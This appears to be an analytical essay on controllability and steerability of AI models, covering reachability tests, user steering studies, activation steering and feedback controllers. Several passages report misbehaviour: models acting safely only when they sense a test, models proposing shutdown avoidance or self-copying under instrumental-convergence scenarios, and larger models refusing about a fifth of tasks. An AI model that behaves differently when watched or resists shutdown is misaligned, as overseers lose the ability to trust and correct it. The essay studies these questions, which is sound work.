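| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality | Part | All | All |
| Even or odd number | Part | All | Part |
| String of 1 to 10 characters | Under 80% | Under 80% | 80% |
| Average word length of 2 to 10 letters | 18% | 7% | 61% |

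Qwen3-4B could reach every level of formality but only 7% of the range for word length, where it tended to produce stock sentences about a cat on a mat or a quick brown fox. Testing formality alone would not have revealed this limitation.

Cheng and colleagues also tested models that generate images from text. When they asked for between 0 and 20 objects on a white background, the best model, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.52 objects, although it drew more objects when asked for more. Each run started from a blank context, so the experiment tested reachability from one starting point rather than control from many. Placing an object in a given part of the image was harder, and the models tended to put it in the centre wherever it was requested.

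In the strangest result, FLUX-s and another model, SDXL, produced images across the full range of colour saturation, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. Cheng and colleagues call the models "theoretically controllable" in a caption and call saturation "not controllable" in the main text. By their own definition the caption is right, because every level results from some request. A patient user might even build a lookup table and find, for example, that asking for 80% gives 30%, but most people would not call that being in control of the picture.

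### Coverage and average performance

These results show that formal controllability and high average performance can each occur without the other. In the saturation test, coverage was full but accuracy was very low. SmolLM3-3B was highly accurate on average on even and odd numbers but failed the controllability test.

An invented case shows how the second result can happen. Suppose a model gives the right kind of number from 54 of 57 openings, but from the other three it always gives an odd one. If half the requests are for even numbers, its accuracy is about 97%. From those three openings, however, no request gets an even number, so "even" drops out of the estimated controllable set. (Strictly, it still belongs in the α-controllable set at α = 0.1, since 54 out of 57 is about 95%. SmolLM3-3B's failure might be of this kind.)

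An overseer would want to know about those three openings. The chatbot that gives formal answers 95% of the time might fail at random, or it might fail in every conversation that begins with an angry complaint. Its score would be the same either way. The operator can respond to a random failure by asking again, but if the complaint causes the failure, nothing the operator types will work. Testing the whole reachable set from many openings can distinguish these cases, which is the best reason to think that formal controllability gives overseers information that a performance score does not.

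An evaluator can still test for the wrong kind of coverage. Suppose the readout is whether an AI agent has stopped. Because $p$ is 0.05, "stopped" would count as reachable even if only one stop instruction in ten worked, which is far too unreliable for an emergency stop. The overseer needs a stop instruction that works nearly every time from nearly every situation, and this requires calibration as well as reach.

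Full coverage can also be a danger. If the readout is toxicity, anybody can obtain very toxic text from a model that is controllable over the full range. Cheng and colleagues give an invented example in which a developer wants to know whether prompting can bring a model's toxicity to any level between 0 and 0.4. The samples cover 0 to 0.07 and 0.5 to 0.8, so the developer concludes that the target range is not reachable. An official would probably worry more that prompts had produced scores of up to 0.8. (The example also seems to contain a slip, since it asks for 2,204 samples where the formula gives 5,073.) *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* distinguishes steering by authorised people from steering by attackers, and full coverage is desirable only for the former. Cheng and colleagues do suggest estimating reachable sets under adversarial inputs, which would deal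 with attackers directly.

### Who chooses the readout

Each of these verdicts depends on the tester's choice of readout, range of inputs and range of openings. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not carry over if any of these changes, and they make the tester responsible for choosing well.

The readout in the formality experiment measured only formality, so a response could succeed without meeting the rest of the request. When Qwen3-4B was asked for a story that was 25.65% formal, its second attempt was "i'm really fed up with the rain today". The scorer rated this 25.24% formal and the conversation ended in success, though most people wouldn't call it a story. A law firm with its own idea of formal English would have to run the test again with its own scorer, and it might get a different result for the same model.

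The openings matter just as much. Cheng and colleagues used openings unrelated to the task, and they cite earlier work that found models need longer conversations when the prompt conflicts with the user's request. The test was therefore fairly easy, and it offers no assurance about a conversation in which someone has spent an hour trying to talk the model out of its instructions.

A readout of the text also leaves out what happens inside the model. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) distinguishes state controllability, the ability to bring the internal state to any value, from output controllability, the ability to produce any output. Many internal states can produce the same output, so controlling the output may leave much of the internal state uncontrolled, as in Kalman's example of the two subsystems.

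Perrier includes reachability analysis among the tools that could provide assurances to governments, and Cheng and colleagues mention policy and deployment as possible uses of their test. The test could well serve that purpose, but a certificate that a model is "95% certain to be controllable" would mean very little unless it stated the three choices behind it. The mathematics cannot determine who should make those choices, and a developer who picks the readout also decides what the public is being assured about.

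### Controllability as a training target

Cheng and colleagues list "enforcing controllability during training" as one future use. This would make formal controllability an optimisation target in the full sense.

*When control meets large language models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar approach already applied to internal states. It uses a variant of Mamba, a type of language model whose internal state follows equations much like Kalman's. The variant's designers write its matrices in a form that guarantees controllability. According to the survey, enforcing controllability, observability and stability improves training efficiency and perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Controllability here is a means to better performance, and it gives an overseer no added power because the controller is whatever text enters the model.

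Training for coverage of outputs would be closer to what an overseer wants, but coverage alone would be a poor target. A model could ignore the request and write text of random formality, spread evenly over the ten bins. Each bin would then receive about 10% of the samples from every opening, which is above the 5% threshold, so the model would probably pass with full coverage. The image models came fairly close to this on saturation. A developer who rewarded only coverage could therefore end up with a model that scores perfectly but that nobody can direct.

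Adding calibration to the target would rule out this failure, since random output has an average error of one third. A model could still learn to get good scores from one formality scorer alone, because a readout that developers train against can stop tracking what people wanted it to measure. A regulator could make that harder by choosing the readout after training or by keeping it from the developer. The regulator would then benefit from the guarantee not transferring between readouts, because a developer who had trained the model to pass with one scorer would still have to find out how it does with another.

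## A test of whether users can get what they want

Cheng and colleagues left open whether ordinary users could find the inputs that make a model produce a given output. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025) tested this in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*. They showed ordinary users a picture that an image generator had made and asked them to get the same generator to make it again. Other people compared the copies with the originals and judged 60% of the copies unsatisfactory.

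Vafa and colleagues call this poor steerability. A sceptic could say that steerability is only product quality. If so, a steering score has about as much to do with oversight as image sharpness does.

### Producibility and steerability

A model's producible set is everything it can generate. Producibility is the quality and breadth of that set, and many benchmarks measure only producibility. Vafa and colleagues define steerability as how well a user with a specific goal can guide the model to it. Trials with real users usually measure the two together. When a user is disappointed with a picture, the model may have been unable to make a better one, or the user may have been unable to guide the model to it.

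To separate them, Vafa and colleagues represent a user's goal by a reward function $r$, which scores every possible output by how well it serves that user. Let $X$ be all possible outputs, $S_m$ the producible set of model $m$, and $h(m,r)$ the output that the user actually gets. An asterisk marks the best score available in a set. The user's shortfall then splits in two:

$$r_X^* - r(h(m,r)) = \underbrace{(r_X^* - r_{S_m}^*)}_{\text{producibility gap}} + \underbrace{(r_{S_m}^* - r(h(m,r)))}_{\text{steerability gap}}$$

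Suppose somebody wants a poster and would give the ideal one 10 points. The best poster that one generator can make is worth 9 to them, but after five attempts they have one worth 5. The producibility gap is 1 and the steerability gap is 4. A second generator's best poster is worth only 6, but they get it on the first attempt. Its total shortfall is 4 rather than 5, so it serves this person better even though its best poster is worse.

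Nobody can observe a user's $r$ directly, and searching the whole producible set for its best member is hardly practical. Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems by using a picture the model has generated as the goal. They show the user this picture and score the user's result by its distance $d$ from it, as judged by other people. Because the model has already made the target, the best producible picture is at distance zero, and the steerability gap equals $d$.

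A model that can make only one picture is perfectly steerable by this measure, as the researchers themselves point out. They demonstrated a milder version of the problem by limiting one model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, to a few random seeds, which fix the noise from which a picture starts. With fewer seeds, users came closer to their targets, but the model could not get as close to pictures from other generators. A developer can therefore raise a steerability score by making the model worse, so the score means little without a measure of producibility beside it.

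### What users managed

The image study covered ten models, including DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3 and four versions of Stable Diffusion. Vafa and colleagues recruited 277 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and collected five attempts at each of 554 target pictures. After each attempt, the user saw the result and could rewrite the prompt. Separate raters said they would be very satisfied with the result in 10% of cases and very unsatisfied in 27%. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones from the same family.

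Practice helped less than one might expect. Raters judged the fifth attempt closer to the target than the first 62% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Users' best attempts did beat their first ones, by 23% on DreamSim, a neural network's similarity score intended to mirror human judgement. But the best of five tries will usually beat the first even if nobody learns anything. To see how much of the improvement was luck, Vafa and colleagues had the language model GPT-4o rewrite users' first prompts without seeing either picture. With as many tries as the users had, these blind rewrites achieved 52% of the users' improvement, and with 20 tries they achieved 87%. (The researchers asked for more detailed descriptions, which may help whatever the target is, so this was not pure luck either.)

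The users' wording was only part of the problem. In 54% of cases, judges thought that a user's first prompt described the target better than it described the picture the model had made from it. Perfect copies would presumably also give about 50%, because the judges would have to guess, but most of these copies were poor. The result therefore suggests that the model departed from the prompt roughly half the time, and that in the other cases the prompt fitted the wrong picture at least as well as the target.

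Chance also explains some of the gap. Users did not know the seed behind the target, so even the caption that produced it would probably have given them a different picture. In a further survey, Vafa and colleagues let users choose seeds, which made no significant difference. This is not surprising, since choosing from billions of seeds helps users little if they don't know the right one.

A smaller study tested five language models with 62 people and 118 headlines. Each person had to get a model to turn a news headline into a particular target version, without using words that appeared only in the target. Raters were very satisfied with 17% of the results, and the last attempt beat the first 47% of the time, about what chance would give. The ban on those words stops people from dictating the answer, but it also makes the task somewhat artificial, because a journalist who wanted to name a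 television series in a headline would type its name. One user whose target mentioned *The Sopranos* instead told the model to "highlight the high-pitched voice of the artist", presumably as a hint, and got "High Notes of Heredity".

All of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the percentages may well be out of date.

### A better steering method

Vafa and colleagues then tried a steering method that needs fewer words. The user writes one prompt and, in each later round, sees two variations on the current picture and either moves to one of them or stays put. The program makes a variation by mixing noise into $z$, the internal numbers from which the model generates the current picture:

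$$z' = \frac{(1-s)z + s\epsilon}{\sqrt{s^2 + (1-s)^2}}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is fresh noise and $s$, between 0.1 and 1, sets the size of the change. At $s = 1$ the user gets an entirely new picture from the same prompt. The denominator keeps the spread of the numbers constant.

In one version, reinforcement learning chose $s$ for each round. Over 60,000 simulated sessions, a program that could see the target always picked the most similar picture, and the reward was the gain in DreamSim similarity. Then 500 real people tried the methods on a single older model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. The targets were either ordinary pictures or tile patterns, which are hard to put into words. The table shows how much closer the last picture was than the first on DreamSim, and how often it was closer at all:

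| Steering method | Ordinary pictures: gain | Closer | Tiles: gain | Closer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompts | 0.025 | 55% | 0.029 | 56% |
| Suggested pictures | 0.040 | 62% | 0.053 | 67% |
| Suggested pictures with reinforcement learning | 0.053 | 74% | 0.072 | 71% |

The improvement in similarity was more than twice as large with suggested pictures and reinforcement learning as with text prompts, but it was still small. In the larger study, users of newer models gained about 0.056 over five attempts with text alone. The people and models differed, so the comparison is rough, but a better model may help users about as much as a better steering method.

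DreamSim supplied both the training reward and the final score, so this was performance tuning in the full sense. It was fairly benign, though, because the program had no access to the targets when real people used it and could raise the score only by offering them more useful choices.

### What the score measures

The sceptic is wrong to equate steerability with the quality of a model's output, because people often could not get the picture they wanted from models that make excellent pictures. But steerability is still part of product quality in a wider sense. The two gaps in the decomposition add up to how far the product falls short of what its user wanted, and the raters answered much the same question as they would in a customer survey.

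Whether the score also measures a user's power to direct the system depends on its construct validity, a term from psychology for how well a test measures the concept it is meant to measure. A spelling test, for example, is a good measure of spelling but a poor one of literary talent. The copying task seems a reasonable measure of whether users can get a model to produce a fixed target. Someone who can't reproduce a picture in front of them will probably also struggle to produce one they imagine.

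People often have no fixed target. *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* distinguishes steering tasks, which have a clear goal and an objective benchmark, from creative tasks, in which people improve their results more by exploring and choosing. *Expertise elevates AI usage* (2025) compared professional artists with laypeople on one task of each kind, copying a reference picture and making one as different from it as possible. Someone who changes their mind halfway through and likes the result better has arguably directed the system well, but would fail the copying task.

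Assigned goals can also omit the goals that matter most to a user's power. Suppose a developer trains a language model never to criticise the government. Testers who draw their targets from its output will never pick a critical article, so the model might get an excellent steerability score even though users can't get something they badly want. This loss would be part of the producibility gap, but a measurement of that gap would detect it only if someone had included critical articles among the things people want.

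The score depends on the users as well as the system. In a comparison of DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 reported by MIT Sloan, about half of the improvement in image similarity came from the better model and half from users adjusting their prompts to it. A steerability score could therefore rise as people get used to a model, even if the model doesn't change.

Steerability arguably matters for reasons that a customer survey would miss. When a model is hard to steer, everyone who uses it is stuck with its defaults, which reflect the developer's choices, deliberate or not. If a Quaker school and an army recruiter both ask for a poster about courage, each should be able to get one that fits their own idea of courage. Good steerability lets people pursue their own aims without the developer having to decide who is right. Bentley (2025), in *The Steerability of Generative Models*, asks how to make everything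 that a model can produce easily accessible to people, and describes the aim as "bicycles for the mind".

This seems right but incomplete, and it means the choice of steering method affects more than convenience. According to The Decoder's summary of what appears to be the same experiment that MIT Sloan describes, DALL-E 3 lost some of its advantage when a language model automatically rewrote users' prompts. Rewriting meant to help users can evidently make it harder for them to get what they want. Rodriguez, Miscouridou and Borovykh (2025), in *Concept Reachability in Diffusion Models*, found that users might benefit from other controls, because steering a model internally often reaches concepts that prompts reach poorly.

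### When others have reason to stop the user

The argument from autonomy assumes that users should get what they want. Suppose a user wants a letter that will persuade pensioners to hand over their savings. Every improvement in steerability brings him closer to a convincing one. The decomposition gives his reward function the same weight as anyone else's and has no term for the pensioners. If the model could write the letter but refuses, the refusal adds to the steerability gap, so a safeguard that works makes the score worse. Testers could average over acceptable goals only, but someone would need the authority to decide which goals are acceptable, and a better measure of distance wouldn't provide it.

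Hoscilowicz's *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* deals with this kind of user by separating authorised from unauthorised steerability. Safety needs high authorised steerability, so that an order to stop or refuse works, while security needs low unauthorised steerability, so that attackers fail. Whether the fraudster counts as authorised depends on the definition. The paper's main definition covers builders and users, which seems to include him. The abstract mentions only builders, and the conclusion refers to benign operators. Either would exclude him, but somebody would still have to judge who is benign.

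Hoscilowicz also tested whether more capable models are harder to steer. One fear is that capable systems will avoid shutdown or copy themselves, because doing so helps with almost any other goal, a tendency known as instrumental convergence. The test gave six versions of the Qwen3 language model 76 scenarios designed to bring out such behaviour. A short instruction at the end of each prompt either encouraged the behaviour or forbade it, and another language model judged the responses. "Base" versions have had only their original training, "Instruct" versions have had more training in following instructions, and "Thinking" versions are optimised for longer reasoning. The table shows how often the responses proposed or endorsed the behaviour:

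| Version | Parameters | Encouraged | Forbidden | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 4 billion | 65.9% | 23.5% | 42.4 |
| Base | 30 billion | 60.0% | 25.4% | 34.7 |
| Instruct | 4 billion | 71.8% | 4.2% | 67.6 |
| Instruct | 30 billion | 81.7% | 2.8% | 78.9 |
| Thinking | 4 billion | 81.7% | 9.9% | 71.8 |
| Thinking | 30 billion | 73.2% | 4.2% | 69.0 |

The larger Instruct and Thinking models were no harder to restrain than the smaller ones. When the behaviour was forbidden, their rates were 1.4 and 5.6 points lower. Hoscilowicz rightly warns against reading much into differences of a few points. The percentages for these versions fit 71 scored responses rather than 76, which would make 1.4 points one response and 5.6 points four. The difference in rates between encouraging and forbidding the behaviour grew with size only in the Instruct versions, and shrank in the other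 two. The results therefore give little evidence that larger models are easier to steer. They do count against the idea that larger models must be harder to steer, though 30 billion parameters is probably small by current standards.

Refusals account for some of the restraint. When the behaviour was forbidden, the larger Instruct and Thinking models refused about a fifth of the tasks on safety grounds, compared with under 6% for the smaller ones. Refusing may be safer, but it doesn't help a user with a legitimate task.

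Hoscilowicz measures steerability as the difference between the two rates, so the score combines obedience to a careful operator with obedience to an attacker. A model that never showed the behaviour under either instruction would score zero, yet a safety official would probably prefer it to all six models. Both instructions also appeared in the same place in the prompt, and nothing established who had written them or whether that person was authorised to do so. The test therefore measures how much anyone who can write in the prompt can change a model's behaviour.

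The problem is worst for models whose parameters anyone can download, because an attacker can retrain them until they stop refusing. Hoscilowicz considers several remedies, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model or designing it so that retraining ruins it, but judges that the only one in wide use is to keep the parameters private and let people use the model through a company's servers. The company can then watch for misuse and update its safeguards. Attackers can still get round these with prompts, but they can no longer retrain the model at will. The company also decides who may change the model's instructions, so it can grant or withdraw an honest user's power to direct the model.

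## Steering a model through its internal representations

When a company keeps a model's parameters on its own servers, outsiders also have no access to the model's activations, the numbers that each layer computes while the model processes a text. Activation steering changes these numbers directly, and engineers set a single number, α, to control how strongly the change pushes the model towards a behaviour. Developers can use steering to raise a model's score, and auditors can use it to find out how a model would behave if, for example, it were less likely to classify its situation as a test.

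### From examples to a direction

The usual method begins with contrasting examples. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tried it on 50 behaviours. For each one they wrote five prompts to bring the behaviour out and five to bring out its opposite or something neutral, and paired every prompt with 20 questions. They ran the resulting 200 examples through Llama 3.1 8B, a model with eight billion parameters, and recorded its activations at layer 15. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction $v$, the steering vector. The engineer then adds a multiple of $v$ to the activation $x$ at the same layer while the model writes a new answer:

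$$v = \bar{x}_{+} - \bar{x}_{-}, \qquad x' = x + \alpha v$$

Suppose an activation had only two numbers. If formal answers average (3, 1) and casual ones average (1, 2), then $v$ is (2, −1). If the activation is (1.5, 2) partway through an answer, steering with α = 0.5 moves it to (2.5, 1.5), much closer to the formal examples. Steering with α = 5 moves it to (11.5, −3), far from both sets, and the later layers have to work from that value. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but too large an α can push them away from both sets in the same way.

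The subtraction doesn't determine α. Bas and Novak also found practically no correlation (−0.045) between how far apart a behaviour's two sets of examples lay and how easy the behaviour was to steer. Engineers therefore have to try several strengths, score the answers and keep the strength that scores best. More examples do seem to help. In Bas and Novak's illustration, which uses a vegan persona, vectors built from more examples could be applied more strongly before the answers broke down.

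There are other ways to find and use a direction. *Understanding AI from the Inside* mentions taking it from a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns to recognise a concept in the activations. Engineers can also remove a direction instead of adding one. With $r$ as a direction of length 1, the operation that Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, call directional ablation is

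$$x' = x - r\,(r^{\top}x)$$

This takes away however much of the direction the activation contains, so there is no strength to choose.

### Which behaviours respond

Bas and Novak compared steering with simply telling the same model what to be ("You are…"). Another language model, GPT-4.1, scored how strongly the answers showed each trait, from 0 to 100:

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
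|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

On style, steering produced double spacing well enough but often did worse than prompting at capital letters. On single behaviours, steering scored over 60 points higher than prompting for hallucination (making things up), but 40 to 60 points lower for Marie Curie and the role of a doctor.

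Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a disposition the model already has but cannot supply knowledge, such as the facts of Curie's life. This is plausible, but the results of their experiment on steering strength don't fit it well. Persona archetypes and style cues peaked highest in that experiment, while personality traits and misaligned behaviour peaked lower and faded sooner. Bas and Novak don't explain the reversal. Public figures did badly in both experiments, so the claim about knowledge looks firmer. The study also covered only one layer of one fairly small model, and the judge may have preferred exaggerated performances to subtle ones.

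Steering made the answers much less relevant and coherent. The average score for relevance to the question was 44.0 with steering, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 for the two models that received prompts instead. Coherence fell to 49.3 from about 88. As the steering strength increased, the trait became more pronounced up to a point and then faded, while relevance and coherence only got worse. The strength that produces the most extraverted answers may well make them ignore the user's question.

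Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how well steering works as the target becomes more specific in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* They call the property controllability, but they measure how well answers match a target, which is steerability. Their benchmark covers three domains (personality, sentiment and language features), each at three levels of detail. At the first level the target might be enthusiasm, at the second enthusiasm through celebratory emphasis, and at the third the word "hooray". Each level of each domain has eight targets, with 70 questions for training, 5 for choosing the steering strength and 30 for testing. A language model scored the answers from 0 to 4 for the target concept, for following the instruction and for fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three scores, which a single low score pulls down sharply.

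The table shows the results for Gemma-2-9B, averaged over the three domains:

| Method | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.19 | 1.18 | 0.07 |
| Prompt without examples | 2.96 | 3.21 | 3.12 |
| Difference of averages | 3.00 | 2.85 | 0.09 |
| Vector trained on the examples | 3.02 | 2.72 | 1.92 |

(Xu and colleagues give slightly different averages for the difference method in their text, 2.76 at the first level and 0.07 at the third.) The ordinary steering vector worked as well as prompting for a general tendency, but for an exact word it worked hardly better than no steering. One likely reason is that an average over many examples mostly captures what they share throughout, and a single word contributes little to that. Training the vector helped, but it still did much worse than a prompt. The other two models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, showed the same pattern.

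Rules often set exact requirements, because an inspector can check these more easily than a tendency. Steering is poorly suited to enforcing such rules. For instance, a law might require a chatbot to state that it is a machine. A steering vector would be a poor way to comply, and ordinary software that adds the sentence would be better than either a vector or a prompt.

### The choice of score

Xu and colleagues chose the strength of each vector by testing it on separate questions. This is performance tuning, and the result depends on what the tester counts as a good answer. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) show how much this choice affects the result. They steered several small models towards 100 concepts, such as electrical circuits, while the models answered unrelated questions. A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for expressing the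 concept, following the instruction and fluency.

One of the models Castillo and colleagues tested was Pythia-2.8B, which they had trained further to hold conversations. On this model, the difference-of-averages method had its highest concept score, 1.11, at a strength of 6, the greatest they tried. But it scored only 0.15 for following instructions and 0.03 for fluency at that strength, so the judge was finding traces of the concept in incoherent text. For a later experiment, the researchers instead chose the strength with the best harmonic mean of concept and fluency. This was 0.2, one-thirtieth of the strength that gave the highest concept score, and the concept score there was only 0.50. Since 0.2 was the lowest strength above zero that they tried, a lower one might have had a better harmonic mean.

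Pythia is an extreme case. The same method gave usable, though not very good, results on Qwen2.5-3B. At strength 1.5, it scored 0.94 for the concept and a combined 0.92 for instructions and fluency.

The choice of score also decides which method wins. Castillo and colleagues built their own model, Mancelle-3B, with a second input for steering alone. The second input takes a list of features that the coming text should or should not have, drawn from a vocabulary of 844, and the main model learned during its original training to write accordingly. This is a steering method, but not the usual kind of activation steering, because nobody adds a vector to a finished model. The table compares it with three others. The last column gives how much of the concept score survived when a program added text to the user's question to suppress the concept:

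| Method and model | Concept | Instructions | Fluency | Harmonic mean | Kept under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages, Pythia | 1.11 | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 71% (at strength 0.2) |
| Steering input, Mancelle-3B | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 | 1.27 | 92% |
| Prompting after special training, Pythia | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 | 1.46 | 85% |
| Ordinary prompting, Qwen2.5-3B | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 | 1.51 | 26% |

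The harmonic means here combine the averages in the first three columns. Averaging each answer's own harmonic mean instead could give a lower figure but not a higher one. Specially trained prompting ranks first on the concept score alone, while ordinary prompting ranks first on the harmonic mean. Mancelle-3B keeps the largest share of its score under attack. Reporting only the first column could make the vector that destroyed Pythia's English look nearly as good as ordinary prompting on Qwen.

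The judge's marks are rough. Three people rated 150 of the answers, and they agreed exactly with the judge on 60% of concept marks, 53% of instruction marks and 42% of fluency marks. They did not agree with each other much more often, except on fluency. The judge was strict about fluency, giving only 1 to most answers that the raters thought deserved 2, so 0.97 probably understates how readable Mancelle-3B is. But no answer that the judge gave 0 for fluency got a 2 from the raters, so there is little reason to doubt that Pythia's answers had collapsed.

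Resistance to attack matters more to an overseer than the other columns do, because a restriction does little if any user can talk the model out of it. In Mancelle-3B, the user's text cannot change the steering input, which partly separates authorised from unauthorised steering. Castillo and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who can write directly into the model's internals weaken its steering about as much as they weaken other methods. Protecting the input also does not determine who gets to use it.

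### A mechanism for governance?

Activation steering has several properties that would suit a governance mechanism. The layer, the vector and the strength completely specify an intervention, and the operator can log all three with every answer. Setting the strength to zero reverses the intervention because the model's parameters have not changed, whereas reversing fine-tuning requires a copy of the old parameters. A regulator could in principle require children's chatbots to apply a vector against flattery at some minimum strength, and an inspector could check the logs.

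*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) says that steering usually requires less data than fine-tuning and takes little computation to apply. *From Attribution to Action* (2026) argues that people can use steering to test explanations of a model's behaviour and then act on them. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, steering can also show whether a pattern found by a probe affects the model's output. A probe may recognise deception from a pattern in the activations that has no influence on the output. If steering along the same direction consistently makes the model more or less deceptive, the pattern is probably part of the cause.

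Steering gives auditors an advantage over reading transcripts. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and a model that behaves well only in tests will pass them. Anthropic addressed this problem in its alignment assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the *Claude Sonnet 4 5 System Card* (2025) has a section on evaluation awareness. According to *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026), the model gave almost no unsafe responses in standard tests, but unsafe behaviour increased when Anthropic steered against the model's awareness of being evaluated, and the misalignment rate reached 8% in one trial.

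Anthropic used the technique again on Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. According to the system card, as quoted by thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*, suppressing the model's representations of being evaluated modestly increased some misaligned behaviour. The model cooperated more with harmful system prompts and with misuse, but results on other evaluations changed little. Anthropic also used other interpretability methods in that assessment, including attribution graphs.

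In Manheim and Homewood's terms, this is oversight because the aim is to detect failures, even though it changes the model while it runs. It is probably the best use of steering for governance so far. A near-zero score would have been misleading by itself, and the steered tests gave people outside the company a reason to distrust it.

It is less clear how well these results predict behaviour in ordinary use. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a forum post, calls the 8% rate more realistic than the original score. That would be right if the vector had removed only the suspicion of being tested. But Anthropic offers another explanation for the Opus 4.6 result, which is that the model may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. In that case, the steering would have disabled part of a safeguard that also works outside tests. Thezvi adds that steering reduced the model's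 mentions of being evaluated but had much less effect on its unspoken awareness.

Cheng and colleagues formally test which outputs a user's inputs can produce, and the same question of reachability applies to internal states. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* claims that steering can put a model into states that no prompt would produce. The two-number example shows how this might happen, since (11.5, −3) lies far outside anything the examples produced. Bad behaviour in such a state shows that steering can make the model misbehave, but not that any user will see it do so. The 8% figure is therefore better evidence that the original score depended on the test conditions than of how often the model misbehaves in use.

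Finally, an auditor can steer a model only with access to its activations. For a model like Claude, the developer decides who has that access. The Sonnet 4.5 card also covers outside tests by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research, but the steering result came from Anthropic's own researchers, who chose to run the test and publish what they found.

### How reliable the dial is

A log of layer, vector and strength records what the operator did to the model, but not what happened as a result. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that in some datasets steering moves nearly half of the examples in the opposite direction to the one intended. An average can easily hide this. Suppose a vector against flattery makes 55 of 100 conversations less flattering by 3 points each and the other 45 more flattering by 2. The average improves by 0.75 points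 and the log shows the same correct setting 100 times, so neither reveals that 45 conversations got worse.

The label on a vector can also be wrong. If the examples of flattery are longer than the rest, the vector will partly represent length. Bas and Novak cite earlier research in which such accidental differences contributed substantially to the effect of steering. An inspector can't tell from a vector's several thousand numbers that it concerns flattery, and would also need the examples used to build it. A system prompt is as easy to log and reverse as a vector, and an inspector can at least read it.

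*Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) reports that a direction along which a concept is easy to detect can suppress the concept when engineers add that direction to the activations. This undermines the idea that a good monitor can also serve as a good control. A system could seem to meet both of TS 8200's conditions, with a direction that accurately shows when a model is being deceptive and an input that changes the model, even though subtracting that direction to reduce deception would increase it.

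A test that finds no effect is also hard to interpret, because a model may be able to deceive even if an auditor's attempt to steer it towards deception does nothing. *How Does Controllability Emerge In Language Models During Pretraining?* (She, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested steering on saved copies of one model, CrystalCoder, from successive stages of its training. Steering towards anger had no notable effect until about 68% of the way through, although the model could already express anger before then. Fear also became steerable fairly early, while sadness, surprise and disgust came later, and their results were still inconclusive at the end of training.

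Models may also detect the intervention. *Steering Awareness* (2025) describes earlier tests in which Claude models detected injected vectors only unreliably, but finds that much smaller models can be trained to detect them reliably. An auditor trying to remove clues that a model is in a test would add a new one if the model detected the injected vector.

Steering can still be useful to auditors, but they have to audit the steering too. For instance, they could apply a random vector of the same size to see whether any push of that size would have the same effect. *SteerCheck* (2026) examines activation-steering audits against criteria fixed in advance. It reports that some of the criteria were not met and that effects depended on the model, and it avoids presenting its method as a safety guarantee. There is also little research on how well people can use these tools. The most comprehensive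 human evaluation of steering that *From Attribution to Action* found tested whether 190 participants could perceive the emotion that researchers had steered a model towards, which is a much easier task than an inspector would face.

Bas and Novak warn policymakers against treating steering as a "silver bullet" for alignment. They also point out that attackers can use it, since anyone with access to a model's activations can amplify dangerous behaviour with simple arithmetic and no retraining.

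### Feedback inside the model

Engineers usually deal with an unreliable control by adding feedback, in which a device repeatedly measures the error and corrects it. Nguyen and colleagues do this for steering with a PID controller, a standard industrial device that combines three kinds of correction. In a heater, for example, the proportional part sets the output by how far the room is below the target temperature. Used alone, it may leave the room slightly too cold when a window is open. The integral part adds up past errors and raises the output until the gap closes. The derivative part responds to how fast the error is changing, which keeps the room from getting too hot.

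In the model, layers take the place of moments in time. The error $r_k$ at layer $k$ is the difference between the average activations of two sets of examples, one with the desired behaviour and one without. The steering vector for that layer is

$$u_k = a\,r_k + b\,(r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{k-1}) + c\,(r_k - r_{k-1})$$

where the constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ set the weights of the proportional, integral and derivative parts. Along a single direction, suppose that the error is 4, then 3, then 2, and the constants are 1, 0.1 and 0.05. The correction at the third layer is 2 + 0.7 − 0.05 = 2.65. Ordinary steering, which Nguyen and colleagues show to be a controller with only the proportional part, would add 2.

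Proofs show that, in proportional-integral-derivative (PID) steering, the proportional part alone can leave a lasting error, the integral part cancels as much of the disturbance as steering can act on, and the derivative part reduces overshoot. In a test with 1,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, a classifier found toxicity in 4.17% of Gemma2-2B's answers before steering and 0.51% after. For Llama3-8B, the rate fell from 5.80% to 0.72%. The best rival methods reached 0.68% on Gemma, a difference within the margin of error, and 1.21% on Llama, where the advantage was clearer. Steering lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by only 1.8 points for Gemma and 0.8 for Llama.

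These are good results, and the proofs come closer than most work on steering to the calculated assurance that Perrier hopes regulators might one day receive. But the proofs concern the average gap between two sets of activations, so they don't limit how toxic any particular answer may be. As Nguyen and colleagues define the method, the feedback also operates on the example sets when engineers compute the vectors, so it apparently never responds to the error in a user's own conversation.

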